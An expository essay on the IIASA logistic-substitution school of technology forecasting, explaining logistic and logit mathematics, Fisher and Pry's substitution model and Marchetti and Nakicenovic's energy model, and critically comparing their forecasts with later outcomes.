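# The IIASA logistic-substitution school of technology forecasting and its track record

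## Logistic curves and market shares

The logistic-substitution school was a small group of researchers who, from the mid-1970s onward, forecast the future of energy, transport and infrastructure by fitting S-shaped curves to market shares. Its central figures, Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) started from what he called a somewhat iconoclastic hypothesis, that coal, oil, gas and nuclear power compete for a market much as brands of soap do, so the same rules might describe both. He plotted American statistics and found that the fuels' market shares had followed smooth curves for more than a century, through wars, depressions and large price swings. He and his colleagues extended such curves decades ahead. Many of those years have now passed,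 so readers can compare the curves with what happened. The comparison also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people now argue in a similar way that AI progress will flatten, since growth follows S-curves.

IIASA was a Cold War experiment in scientific cooperation. By its own account, representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries from the two blocs signed its charter in London on 4 October 1972. The Austrian government gave it the use of a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. From 1973 to 1979, its Energy Systems Program worked on a long-range picture of the world's energy supply and demand, eventually out to 2030. The program's leader, Hafele (1980), held in *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments* that nobody could predict energy use fifty years ahead, so he wrote scenarios instead. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979),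 also in the program, wrote *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*. They thought that detailed economic models fail over fifty years because the parameters, and even the equations, change too quickly. They looked instead for a regularity that had lasted, and settled on the logistic curve.

### From exponential to logistic growth

A quantity W grows exponentially when the amount it gains each year is proportional to the amount already there:

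dW/dt = rW

Here dW/dt is the rate of change of W over time and r is the constant growth rate. Relative growth (the yearly gain divided by the current size) stays at r while the equation holds, and W doubles every 0.693/r years. Marchetti drew such a trend line through world energy consumption since 1860, including wood and farm waste. Its slope was 2 percent a year, a rate at which consumption doubles about every 35 years.

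No population or industry can keep this up indefinitely. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet knew in the 1830s that extending exponential growth far enough gives impossible numbers, and, as Cramer (2003), in *The origins and development of the logit model*, recounts, he asked his pupil Pierre-François Verhulst to look into the problem. Thomas Malthus had already described the checks on population growth in words, and both Belgians wanted them in mathematical form. Quetelet borrowed from mechanics. He proposed that resistance to growth rises with the square of its speed, as air resistance does for a moving body, though Delmas (2004), in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*, notes that he never wrote the equation down. Verhulst tied the resistance to the size of the population instead. In modern notation, his equation of 1838 is

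dW/dt = rW(1 − W/K)

where K is the ceiling. While W is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. When W has filled half of K, relative growth has fallen to half of r, and when W reaches K it stops. The solution of the equation is the logistic curve:

W(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the midpoint, when W is half its ceiling. Absolute growth is fastest then, at rK/4 a year, and the second half of the curve mirrors the first. This symmetry comes from the equation, and the process being measured may not have it. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve that biologists have often used, is asymmetric and grows fastest at about 37 percent of its ceiling. Marchetti and Nakicenovic preferred the logistic because its constants are easy to interpret and estimate.

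Verhulst named his curve "logistic" in 1845 without explaining the name. He estimated the limits of real populations by fitting the curve exactly through three observed values. For Belgium he used the counts of 1815, 1830 and 1845 and got a limit of 6.6 million; for France he got 40 million. Cramer compares these with the populations at the time he was writing, 10.2 million and 58.7 million. In 1847 Verhulst changed the resistance term and raised the Belgian limit to 9.5 million, much closer to the later population. He died two years later, and his model was forgotten for most of the next eighty years.

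Raymond Pearl, a biologist at Johns Hopkins University, and his deputy Lowell Reed arrived at the same curve independently in 1920. Pearl went on to fit it to almost anything that grew, from fruit flies to cantaloupes. His best-known case was the population of the United States, for which he and Reed used the censuses from 1790 to 1910:

population in millions = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 e^(−0.03133x))

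with x counted in years from 1780. The ceiling is 197.27 million and r is about 3.1 percent a year. The midpoint falls where 67.32 e^(−0.03133x) equals 1, which happens at x = 134, or 1914. So every census they used came from before the midpoint, and the last had the country at 47 percent of its supposed maximum.

For twenty years the forecast did well. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with the three later censuses. The curve gave 107.4 million for 1920, against a count of 105.7 million, and 122.4 million for 1930, against 122.7 million. For 1940 it was 3.7 percent too high, at 136.3 million against 131.4 million. Pearl and Reed had always said that a population would keep to its curve only if the conditions of its growth did not change seriously, and that they would refit the curve if the population strayed from it. The 1940 paper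 refitted it to all sixteen censuses, adding thirty years of data. This reduced the typical error of the fitted values from about 1.4 million people to 0.9 million, and lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The population later went far past both the old ceiling and the new, lower one; Cramer puts it at about 270 million.

### Market shares and the logit line

Marchetti's curves describe a different kind of quantity. A market share, f, is the fraction of a market that one technology holds, so it cannot exceed 1 (100 percent), and that number takes the place of K. The equation loses a constant:

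df/dt = a f(1 − f)

Marchetti put it in words: the relative rate at which a new product gains ground is proportional to the part of the market that it has not yet won. That real technologies behave this way is an assumption, which he took from the American researchers John Fisher and Robert Pry. The mathematics that follows from it is short. The solution is the logistic curve with K = 1,

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

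and the share still in other hands is 1 − f. Dividing one by the other gives

f/(1 − f) = e^(a(t − t₀))

The left side is the new technology's sales for every unit that its rivals sell. Within the S-curve, in other words, there is a ratio that grows exponentially and never slows. A technology with 1 percent of the market sells about one unit for every 99 of its rivals; at the midpoint it sells one for one; at 99 percent it sells 99 for one. The natural logarithm of the ratio is simply

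ln[f/(1 − f)] = a(t − t₀)

which is a straight line against time, with slope a, and it crosses zero at the midpoint. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, named this transformation the logit in 1944, and his colleagues laughed at the word for some time.

The logit line accounts for much of the appeal of the IIASA charts. A forecaster can calculate ln[f/(1 − f)] for each year of data, see whether the points lie on a line, and extend the line with a ruler. But Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that the scale makes the top and bottom of the chart very sensitive. A rise from 1 to 2 percent of the market takes up as much height as a rise from 50 to 67 percent, so small errors in the statistics look large when a technology is young or nearly gone. In the middle of the chart, the scale makes the model's errors look small. If the line passes through 50 percent in a year when the true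 share is 55 percent, the point sits only 0.2 units from the line, on an axis that spans 9.2 units between 1 and 99 percent. That gap is about 2 percent of the chart's height, and few readers would notice it.

### Two measures of speed

The slope a fixes how fast a technology spreads, but a slope means little to most readers, so forecasters convert it into years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic used the time from 1 to 50 percent of the market, which they called the time constant. At 1 percent the logit is ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.595, and at 50 percent it is zero. The line climbs a units a year, so

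time constant = 4.595/a

Another common measure is the takeover time, from 10 to 90 percent. The logits at those two shares are −2.197 and +2.197, a distance of 4.394, and so

takeover time = 4.394/a

The two figures differ by less than 5 percent for the same curve, although they cover different stretches of it. (Physicists use "time constant" for something else, the time in which a quantity changes by a factor of e. Here that would be 1/a, a much shorter period.)

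Take a slope of 0.046 a year. The time constant is 4.595/0.046, almost exactly 100 years, and the takeover time is about 96 years. Starting from 1 percent, the share then develops like this:

| Years since the share was 1 percent | Market share (percent) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 25 | 3 |
| 50 | 9 |
| 75 | 24 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 125 | 76 |
| 150 | 91 |
| 200 | 99 |

Marchetti and Nakicenovic put the time a new energy source needs to win half of the world market at 100 years. They concluded that a new source has little effect on its competitors for its first fifty years, which is consistent with the table, where the newcomer holds only 9 percent at that point. Smaller systems moved faster in their data. Hafele gives about sixty years for a new source to win half of the American market, which implies a slope near 0.077, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic found time constants of only 20 or 30 years in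 West Germany, or slopes between 0.15 and 0.23.

### Shares and levels

Pearl's populations and Marchetti's fuel shares follow the same equation, but a population is a level, meaning an open-ended quantity. So are a country's energy use, the number of cars on its roads, and an AI system's score on an open-ended index of capability. A level may well have a ceiling, K, but the forecaster has to estimate it together with r and t₀, and the early part of the curve contains little information about K because growth there is nearly exponential. For a share, K is 100 percent by definition, so the forecaster has to estimate only r and t₀.

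On a logit chart, a forecaster can plot a share directly from the data, and a bend in the line is evidence against the model. To plot a level, the forecaster must first choose the ceiling K in ln[W/(K − W)], and several values of K may give a passably straight line while implying different futures. The meaning of a claim that a quantity "is on an S-curve" therefore depends on whether the quantity is a share or a level. For a level, a prediction that growth will flatten is empty without an estimate of where, and even careful forecasters can get that estimate wrong, as Verhulst and Pearl did when they both put the ceiling far too low.

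Using market shares also creates problems. A technology's share cannot exceed 100 percent, but it may never reach that limit. Marchetti and Nakicenovic observed that a growing fuel usually met a newer competitor first and declined. The forecaster also has to decide what belongs to the market. Marchetti counted wood and farm waste because part of the growth in commercial fuels came from replacing them, and leaving them out would have distorted the total. He could not decide whether a plant that turns coal into synthetic gas should count as a consumer of coal or as a producer of energy in its own right.

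Market shares also don't determine how much energy people will use. Converting Marchetti's curves to tons of coal or barrels of oil requires multiplying each share by total energy consumption, whose future is also uncertain. Marchetti pointed out that a fuel can lose market share without shrinking in absolute terms. Suppose that an old fuel faces a single rival that gains on it with a slope of 0.046, while the total market grows by 2 percent a year. The old fuel's share falls at a relative rate of 0.046 times the rival's share, so its output keeps rising until the rival holds 0.02/0.046, or about 43 percent, of the market. That happens some 94 years after the rival first reached 1 percent. If the market grew by 5 percent a year instead, the old fuel's output would never fall.

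## Fisher and Pry's substitution model, 1957 to 1973

Marchetti took his rule for market shares from John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric. American economists had used S-curves to describe the spread of new technologies since 1957, mainly to learn why some innovations spread faster than others, and they found that profits explained much of the difference. Fisher and Pry kept the curve and left out profits. This made the model much easier to use, but it gave forecasters little warning when a substitution was going to stop before it was complete.

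### The economists' curves

The economist Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn, which yielded more than ordinary corn but required farmers to buy new seed every year. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve for each state to the percentage of corn land planted with hybrid seed. Marchetti and Nakicenovic later summarized his result as showing that hybrid seed replaced the old seed in much the same way everywhere, though the start date and duration varied by state.

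Griliches described each curve with a starting date, a slope and a ceiling, and explained all three by what people stood to earn. Seed companies went first to the places where they expected the best sales, and farmers switched faster where hybrid seed added more to their income. Griliches let the ceiling vary by place instead of assuming that every share would end at 100 percent. In Iowa, practically all the corn land switched to hybrids, but he put the ceiling at only about 80 percent in Texas and Alabama, where switching was profitable for fewer farmers.

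Edwin Mansfield, in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), looked at 12 innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, the diesel locomotive among them. He counted firms, where Griliches had measured acres: how many of the large companies in an industry had introduced the innovation by each date. He reasoned that a firm still holding out becomes more likely to adopt as its competitors do, because their experience makes the step less risky. It is also more likely to adopt if the innovation is more profitable, and less likely if it requires a large investment. A logistic curve follows from this reasoning, and Mansfield estimated its slope as

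slope = industry constant + 0.530π − 0.027S

Here π is the payback period that firms in the industry usually demanded, divided by the innovation's payback period, and S is the initial investment as a percentage of the average firm's assets. For coal, steel and railroads, he found industry constants close to −0.55. With that constant, an innovation that pays for itself twice as fast as firms demand and costs 1 percent of the average firm's assets has a slope of 0.48, so it takes about nine years to spread from 10 to 90 percent of the firms. If it pays for itself only one and a half times as fast, the slope is 0.22 and the spread takes about twenty years.

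The equation matched Mansfield's data almost perfectly, but he had fitted six numbers (four industry constants and two coefficients) to only 12 innovations, so the close match is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a forecaster can use an equation of this kind to estimate how fast an innovation will spread, before it has started to, from its price and what it would save.

### What Fisher and Pry assumed

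General Electric circulated Fisher and Pry's model as a company report in June 1970, and a journal published it the next year. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, treated technological advance as a series of competitions between an old and a new way of meeting the same need. They assumed that once the new way has taken a few percent of the market, it will go on to take the rest. For the speed of the takeover, they assumed the growth equation that Marchetti later borrowed. Fisher and Pry wrote its solution as

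f = ½[1 + tanh α(t − t₀)]

which is the same logistic curve as before, with 2α in place of the slope a. They also introduced the takeover time.

The forecaster estimates both of the model's constants from market data. The model has no terms for profits or investment, and it replaces the ceiling that Griliches estimated with a fixed 100 percent. The forecaster can therefore no longer say anything about a technology that has not yet started to spread, and can measure how a price change affects the slope only after the effect appears in the data.

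Fisher and Pry thought the slope measured how unevenly matched the two competing technologies were. Coccia (2019), in *Killer Technologies*, quotes their statement that the speed of a substitution "is not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance". Their reading is sensible, but it means that a straight logit line requires the mismatch to stay the same for decades, and people often improve the older technology in response to the newer one. Coccia's example is the sailing ship, which shipbuilders improved in many small ways once steamships began to threaten it, although steamships eventually replaced it.

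The IIASA group knew about this difficulty and tried to restore an economic explanation. Vaclav Peterka, who wrote part of the theoretical volume of Marchetti and Nakicenovic's study, assumed that an industry has to earn profits in order to expand, so the more profitable of two technologies grows faster and gains market share. The volume's introduction concedes that this produces a well-behaved logistic curve only if the smoothed difference in profits stays constant over long periods. The group suggested that the regularity of the curves was itself a reason to look for such constant differences. Confirming them with profit data would be an interesting discovery, but without such data the argument only restates that the lines are straight.

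Researchers have also questioned the beginning of the curve. In the Fisher-Pry model, a new product grows exponentially at first. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) found that the early growth of mobile phones, cars, smartphone apps and scientific fields followed a power law instead, meaning that the relative growth rate fell from the start. Other modelers have loosened the equation. One example, mentioned in the survey *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), is the "flexible logistic" that Bewley and Fiebig designed in 1988.

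### Seventeen cases on one line

Fisher and Pry's evidence was 17 substitutions, which Peterka reprinted with their takeover times and midpoints. The last column below, calculated from those two figures, gives the newcomer's share on the fitted curve in 1970, when Fisher and Pry wrote their report.

| New and old product | Takeover time (years) | Midpoint | Share in 1970 on the curve (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
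| Synthetic and natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 74 |
| Synthetic and natural fibers | 58 | 1969 | 52 |
| Plastic and natural leather | 57 | 1957 | 73 |
| Margarine and butter | 56 | 1957 | 73 |
| Electric-arc and open-hearth specialty steel | 47 | 1947 | 90 |
| Water-based and oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 | 58 |
| Open-hearth and Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | over 99 |
| Sulfate and tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 76 |
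| Titanium dioxide and lead-zinc paint pigments | 26 | 1949 | 97 |
| Plastic and hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 | 67 |
| Plastic and other hulls for pleasure boats | 20 | 1966 | 71 |
| Organic and inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | over 99 |
| Synthetic and natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 1948 | over 99 |
| Plastic and metal in cars | 16 | 1981 | 5 |
| Basic-oxygen and open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 70 |
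| Detergent and soap, United States | 8.75 | 1951 | over 99 |
| Detergent and soap, Japan | 8.25 | 1962 | 99 |

The takeover times differ by a factor of seven, and Fisher and Pry wanted to show that the shape was nevertheless the same. They did this by measuring time in units of each technology's own takeover time:

T = 2(t − t₀)/(takeover time)

If the model holds, the ratio of the new product's sales to the old product's is 9 to the power T. At T = −1 the ratio is one to nine, so the new product has 10 percent of the market. At T = 0 the two have equal shares, and at T = 1 the new product has 90 percent. All 17 cases should therefore fall on a single straight line on a logit chart, and they very nearly did. The points furthest from the line were for rubber, because the United States lost most of its natural rubber supply during the Second World War and made a great effort to produce synthetic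 rubber instead.

The agreement is striking, but part of it comes from how Fisher and Pry drew the chart. They shifted each case to its own midpoint and scaled it by its own takeover time, so the curves had to meet near the middle. The remaining test is whether the other points fall on a straight line, and an error of several percentage points is hard to see in the middle of a logit chart. The choice of cases also matters. A product that won 5 percent of its market and then failed would be unlikely to appear on a list of substitutions, so we can't use such a list to estimate how often that happens.

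The last column of the table shows a more basic problem with the claim that substitutions run to completion. By 1970, only six of the 17 newcomers had clearly passed 90 percent on their curves, and specialty steel was about to. The other ten were between 5 and 76 percent, so their completion was still a forecast.

### Oxygen steel in four countries

Pry returned to steel in *Forecasting the diffusion of technology* (1973), another General Electric report. The basic oxygen furnace, which blows pure oxygen through molten iron, makes a batch of steel in under an hour, while an open-hearth furnace needed most of a working day. Pry compared how the new furnace was replacing the older open-hearth and Bessemer processes in Japan, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union. In each country the ratio of new to old followed a straight line. Japan moved first, the United States and West Germany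 shared nearly the same line, and the Soviet Union lagged.

The comparison impressed the IIASA researchers for two reasons. Total steel output rose and fell with the business cycle while the shares moved smoothly, which suggested that forecasters should work with shares. Marchetti also noted that the same law seemed to hold for the Soviet Union's socialist economy, which suggested that the pattern did not depend on a free market.

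Pry's ratio covered only part of the steel industry, however. His straight lines showed oxygen steel relative to only the two processes it was replacing, and he plotted electric furnaces, which mostly melt scrap, on separate curves. Leaving them out of the ratio made little difference in the early 1970s.

### What became of the unfinished cases

Oxygen steel replaced open-hearth steel in the United States, but much more slowly than the fitted curve implied. With a midpoint of 1968 and a takeover time of 10.5 years, oxygen furnaces should have held 99 percent of the two-process market by 1980. American industry statistics for that year put oxygen furnaces at about 60 percent of all steel and open hearths at about 12 percent, which gives oxygen some 83 percent of the two together. The last American open hearths closed in the early 1990s, but oxygen furnaces then lost most of the American market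 to electric furnaces. Electric furnaces made a little over a quarter of American steel in 1980, passed oxygen furnaces in the early 2000s, and have made around 70 percent in recent years. Worldwide, oxygen steel remains the leading process, at around 70 percent, largely because of China.

The Soviet Union never finished the substitution. Open hearths still made about half of its steel around 1990, more than a decade after Japan had shut its last one. Pry's line for the country was correct about the direction of change, but a planned economy could evidently keep old furnaces running for as long as its planners chose.

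The forecast for water-based house paint was closer to a clear success. The curve projected a 90 percent share by the late 1980s, and water-based paint has since become the normal paint for American homes. The shift probably came somewhat later than projected, and the exact share depends on whether house paint includes products such as wood stains and some primers, where oil-based versions survive. Limits on the solvents that evaporate from oil-based paint also contributed to the shift, but the model does not account for them.

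American consumption of margarine passed that of butter in about 1957, the year Fisher and Pry gave as the midpoint of the substitution. By the mid-1970s, according to the US Department of Agriculture's figures, margarine made up a little under three-quarters of the combined total, somewhat below the curve. Its share then declined, partly because of worries about trans fats. Butter overtook it again in the mid-2000s, and by 2010 margarine's share was about 40 percent, compared with 98 percent on the curve. The Fisher-Pry model cannot reproduce such a decline because its equation has no term that could make the new product's share shrink.

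Plastic in cars is the only one of the 17 cases that was still near the start in 1970, so it is the best test of the rule that a few percent is enough. The curve put plastic at about 5 percent in 1970, 50 percent in 1981 and 90 percent in 1989. Cars now contain much more plastic than they did in 1970, but they are still mostly metal by weight. The forecast failed, unless Fisher and Pry meant only a narrow set of parts. One failure doesn't show that the rule is usually wrong, but it is a reason to ask what the new material can do before using the rule. Plastic works well for bumpers and dashboards, but steel is still a cheap way to make a strong body.

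### Locked segments

The forecast for rubber failed in a different way. Synthetic rubber had about three-quarters of the American market in the 1970s, close to the share on the curve, and then stopped gaining. By 2000 its share had slipped to a little under two-thirds, against 97 percent on the curve. Radial tires had become standard in the meantime, and they need more natural rubber than the tires they replaced. Aircraft and heavy truck tires also depend on natural rubber because it resists tearing and stays cooler under load. For these uses, synthetic rubber wasn't a good enough substitute at any price tire makers were likely to pay.

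Theodore Modis, a consultant who has used logistic curves for decades, calls segments like this "locked" in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024), because the old product is safe there from the new one. He says that Fisher and Pry themselves warned that locked segments might keep a substitution from proceeding to completion, but he gives no page or quotation. The abstract of their paper doesn't mention the warning, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic, who built directly on their work, reported the basic assumption without any such exception. The attribution therefore rests on Modis's account.

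In mathematical terms, a locked segment lowers the ceiling. If a quarter of the market is locked, the new product's share follows a logistic curve that flattens at 75 percent. A forecaster who plots it on the usual logit scale, with the ceiling set to 100 percent, will see a line that bends. The steepness of the line at a share f is

r(1 − f/K)/(1 − f)

where r is the slope at the beginning and K is the true ceiling. With K at 0.75, the line still has 96 percent of its original steepness when the product holds 10 percent of the market, and 86 percent when it holds 30 percent. Only at half the market, with two-thirds of the steepness left, does the bend become hard to miss. Ordinary noise in the statistics could easily hide it before then. By the time the locked segment shows in the data, the new product has already taken most of what it will ever take.

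Firms can also create such a segment. Modis (1997) had described a case in an earlier paper, *Genetic Re-Engineering of Corporations*, without using the word "locked". From 1951 to 1973, ballpoint pens greatly reduced American sales of fountain pens. Fountain pen makers lowered their prices, until the average pen cost as little as 72 cents, but kept losing sales. Then they stopped competing. By 1980 the average price had risen to $3.50, and in 1988 one Mont Blanc model sold for $280. According to Modis, the fountain pen became a luxury for executives, its sales recovered, and the two kinds of pen no longer took customers from each other. He thinks fountain pens would have died out if their makers had kept competing.

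Fitting curves to data from the 1950s and 1960s could not have revealed this, because the makers had not yet decided to do it. But an engineer could have explained to a forecaster in advance why tire makers needed natural rubber. Finding that kind of limit means asking who still buys the old product and why, much as Griliches asked why planting hybrid corn was profitable for fewer farmers in Alabama.

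## Marchetti and Nakicenovic's energy model, 1974 to 1979

Fisher and Pry's equation describes one new product displacing one old one, but energy markets have seldom had only two competitors. In the United States, three or four fuels had competed most of the time, and natural gas was already growing while oil was still displacing coal. Marchetti proposed a rule for dividing such a market among its fuels in a lecture in Moscow in November 1974. Over the next five years, he and Nakicenovic turned the rule into a computer program, the logistic substitution model, and ran it on as many energy statistics as they could find.

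### A law without an explanation

If fuels compete like brands of soap, a forecaster can estimate the date and slope of each fuel's line while the fuel is still small. Marchetti concluded that an energy source's destiny seemed "completely predetermined in the first childhood". He thought the size of the reserves had no effect on the speed of substitution. Coal's share of the American market had begun to fall around the First World War, even though the country had practically unlimited coal.

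Marchetti offered no explanation for this and did not think he needed one. When he showed people the curves, he said, they were fascinated, then called the fit too good to be true, then told him to find the explanation before using the curves. He rejected this demand because "laws work or don't work", and the only reason to accept a law is that it passes every sort of test. His example was thermodynamics. Physicists can derive its laws from the motion of molecules, but the laws rest on measurements of heat and pressure and would be just as true if nobody had found the derivation.

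The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists can run new experiments on heat, and the world's energy system has only one history. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977), which developed a theory for Marchetti's curves, noted that a past situation can never be repeated. The tests therefore had to come from other countries or from other parts of the same record. An explanation is also useful in practice, because a forecaster who knows which conditions produce the regularity can check whether they still hold, while one who knows only that the lines have been straight learns of a change when a line bends.

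By 1978 the group had softened its position a little. In the summary of their study, Marchetti and Nakicenovic accepted that a rule with no causal link to existing knowledge meets "very strong psychological barriers", even if it always works. They described this as a problem with the audience, but included two theories of why the curves might be logistic.

Marchetti also found no sign in the energy statistics of the "acceleration of the times" that most people feel. Coal, oil and gas had all spread at about the same slow rate. He suggested that more changes might be going on at once, which would feel like acceleration even if each change were as slow as before. The data supported his finding for world energy, though they covered only three or four fuels. He had no basis for extending the idea to technology in general, since Fisher and Pry's 17 takeover times ranged from 8 to 58 years.

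### How the algorithm divides a market

If a forecaster fits a separate logit line to each of three or more technologies, the shares soon stop adding up to 100 percent. Marchetti solved this by letting one technology at a time take whatever the others leave. He called the rule "first in, first out". In the version that Marchetti and Nakicenovic published in 1979, the forecaster does the following:

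1. List the technologies in the order in which they entered the market.
2. Fit a logit line to each one, using years when its share was rising or falling logistically.
3. Find the oldest technology that is still growing, set its line aside, and give it the remainder of the market.
4. When its growth has slowed and turned into a steady decline, put it on a logit line again, now sloping downward.
5. Give the remainder to the next-oldest technology, and repeat until only the newest is left.

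Take three technologies. A is old and holds 30 percent of the market, and its logit line falls by 0.05 a year. C is new and holds 5 percent, and its line rises by 0.05 a year. B is the oldest one still growing, so it gets the rest, which is 65 percent at the start. If B also followed a logit line rising by 0.05 a year, the three shares would add up to 110 percent after 20 years. Under the remainder rule, the market develops like this:

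| Year | A (percent) | B (percent) | C (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 73.9 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 5.5 | 66.5 | 28.0 |
| 60 | 2.1 | 46.5 | 51.4 |

B gains at first because A loses customers faster than C wins them. After 21 years the two rates are equal and B peaks at 74 percent. Then C gains more each year than A loses, and B shrinks.

The algorithm also needs a test for when B's saturation is over. Let y = ln[f/(1 − f)] be B's position on the logit scale, y′ its slope, and y″ the rate at which the slope changes. At the peak y′ is zero, so y″/y′ is very large just afterward and then falls as the path straightens. Marchetti and Nakicenovic ended the saturation phase when y″/y′ reached its minimum, then extended the path as a straight line with the slope it had at that point.

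With only three technologies, the ratio never reaches a minimum. It keeps falling toward zero as B's path settles toward a slope of −0.05. A minimum appears only when a still newer technology disturbs the path. If a technology D reaches 1 percent in year 40 and rises at the same 0.05 a year, the ratio is smallest around year 58, when B holds 46 percent. B then follows its declining line, C's share becomes the remainder, and C peaks at about 74 percent some 36 years later. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no economic argument for this test. They chose it because it matched a number of substitutions they had looked at, and they said they had defined their added rules from a few cases.

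Under the model's rules, B's own growth rate does not affect its peak once B's share is the remainder. If C had reached 5 percent 20 years later, B would have peaked at 83 percent instead of 74. In the world data, Marchetti and Nakicenovic found peaks of 60 to 70 percent, which they attributed to when new fuels appeared and how slowly the whole system changed.

The rules also prevent newcomers from affecting a technology already in decline, since A's line falls at the same rate whatever C and D do. Marchetti and Nakicenovic ran the world model with nuclear power reaching 6 percent in 2000 and again with 10 percent. In the faster version, nuclear power took its gains almost entirely from natural gas, and coal's decline did not change. They called this "very refreshing, if unexpected", given how hotly people were arguing about nuclear power and coal. But the rules they had written already fixed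 the rate of coal's decline, so faster nuclear growth could not have changed it.

### Three hundred fits

Marchetti and Nakicenovic used a large body of evidence for the time, producing about 300 fits from 60 databases. The fits covered 30 parts of the world energy system, from the whole world to the electricity industry of a single country. They reported that the fits were consistently good, so they chose which examples to print for their teaching value. The world data for coal, oil and gas ran from 1860 to 1974. The time constant was about 100 years for the world and about 50 for France. In West Germany it was about 25 years for oil, and gas seemed to be heading for 15.

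Marchetti and Nakicenovic were most struck by how the shares recovered after shocks. Marchetti had found that the only real departures from the American curves came from coal strikes, and that the old trend soon resumed. In the world chart, depressions and wars left the slopes unchanged, even though total energy use swung widely in the same years. It was as though, they wrote, the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". Any account of energy history has to deal with this regularity, which is real.

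The evidence is weaker than 300 fits would imply, though, because the fits overlap. France appears twice, once in a national series from 1900 and once in a shorter international one, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic ran several datasets both with and without wood. More importantly, most industrial countries moved from coal to oil in the same decades after 1945, bought oil from the same companies and faced the same world prices, so their transitions aren't independent confirmations of a law. Germany's fuel shares were also stable between the wars partly because coal had nearly the whole market, which left little room for change.

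Marchetti and Nakicenovic were open about their choices of data. The world series for wood stopped in 1950 and was so smooth that they suspected statisticians had estimated much of it. They refitted the world model without wood and found that the other curves moved by no more than a few percent of the market, which is reassuring. They left hydropower out of the world data but included it for West Germany. The French lines had a twist at the Second World War, and they wrote that everything would fit again if one assumed that the French energy system had hibernated under the occupation and "canceled" those five years. That may well be what happened, but elsewhere they cited the lines' steadiness through wars as a sign that the law was sound. A model is easier to confirm if its users can exclude a war that disrupts a line and still count other wars as evidence.

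### The backcasts

A good fit to a century of data is weak evidence that a model can forecast, because the curve was fitted to the same years it matches. Marchetti therefore ran backcasts. He extended trend lines from American data of the 1930s and compared oil's calculated share with its actual share up to 1970. The text of the lecture gives the data years as 1930 to 1935, but the chart gives 1930 to 1940. He reported an error of less than 1 percent, even for the years when oil was saturating, and concluded that oil's share in 1965 had been settled thirty years earlier.

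Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted the model to world data for 1900 to 1920 and projected it to the early 1970s. They noted that two points are enough to fix each line, so further data only reduce noise. The curves again stayed close to the data, except for gas, which was off by about 7 percentage points at the end. They pointed out that the prediction ran 50 years ahead, started from a share of 2 percent, and spanned a depression and a war. The error is still large relative to gas's share of the world market, which was a little under a fifth by then.

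Other periods gave similar results. Peterka's report includes Nakicenovic's run on data from 1930 to 1950 and a run in which Peterka fitted his own version of the model to data from 1945 to 1971 and ran it backward. In the postwar run, the boundary between wood and coal came out badly wrong. Peterka traced the problem to the wood figures. Only six of the 27 were real, and he had filled in the other 21 with predictions from an earlier fit. He then merged wood and coal into a single competitor, and the new curves matched the record back to 1900.

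Such tests provide some evidence because the model could have failed them. Coal had about three-quarters of the world market in 1920, and a forecast that it would keep that share would have been about 40 percentage points too high in 1970. The model predicted coal's long decline roughly correctly from twenty years of data, so those years contained information about the next fifty.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic already knew the outcomes they were testing the model against when they designed it. They set the slopes using only early data but used the whole record to decide what kind of model to build. A forecaster in 1920 could not have known the "first in, first out" rule, because coal was only then reaching its peak and no one had yet watched oil saturate. The forecaster would also have had to guess that no new source would matter before 1970, which Marchetti knew. Choices such as which years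 to fit and whether to merge wood with coal are easier for someone who can check the result. Even in good faith, a researcher who tries a few reasonable versions and keeps the best one will usually end up with a smaller error on old data than on new data, and nobody can calculate from the old data how much smaller.

The same goes for Marchetti and Nakicenovic's claim about West Germany, where oil's share peaked around 1973. They argued that a forecaster could have predicted this precisely with data up to 1965, so the oil crisis had not caused it. They may be right, but they wrote this after the peak. The tests would also be more informative if Marchetti and Nakicenovic had run a rival method on the same years, such as extending each fuel's recent growth, to see how much the logistic rules added.

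### Attempts at an economic explanation

Peterka's theory, in which the more profitable technology gains market share, rests on one equation for how companies pay for growth. It assumes that outside money averages zero over the long run. If P is the technology's output, p the market price, c the cost of making one unit and α the capital needed to add one unit of yearly output, then

α dP/dt = P(p − c)

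so output grows at a relative rate of (p − c)/α. Now compare a new and an old technology that sell at the same price and need the same capital per unit. The price is the same for both and cancels out when we subtract one growth rate from the other. The ratio of their shares therefore grows at a constant rate, which gives Fisher and Pry's logit line with a slope of

a = (c_old − c_new)/α

This result explains why market shares can move smoothly while prices and total output fluctuate. It also implies that a new energy source whose yearly cost advantage is worth 4.6 percent of the investment would need a century to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market. A forecaster could use it to calculate a slope from engineering estimates before a technology has any market share, as Peterka did to add nuclear power to the world model.

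For the older fuels he couldn't do this. Nobody knew the capital cost of wood, or how much extra people would pay for the comfort of oil heating, so he had to estimate the economic constants from the market shares. The shares contained little information about them, and different periods sometimes gave very different ratios of capital costs. Setting all the ratios to 1 changed the curves only slightly. The curves can therefore be used without accurate ratios, but their close fit is weak evidence for the economics behind them.

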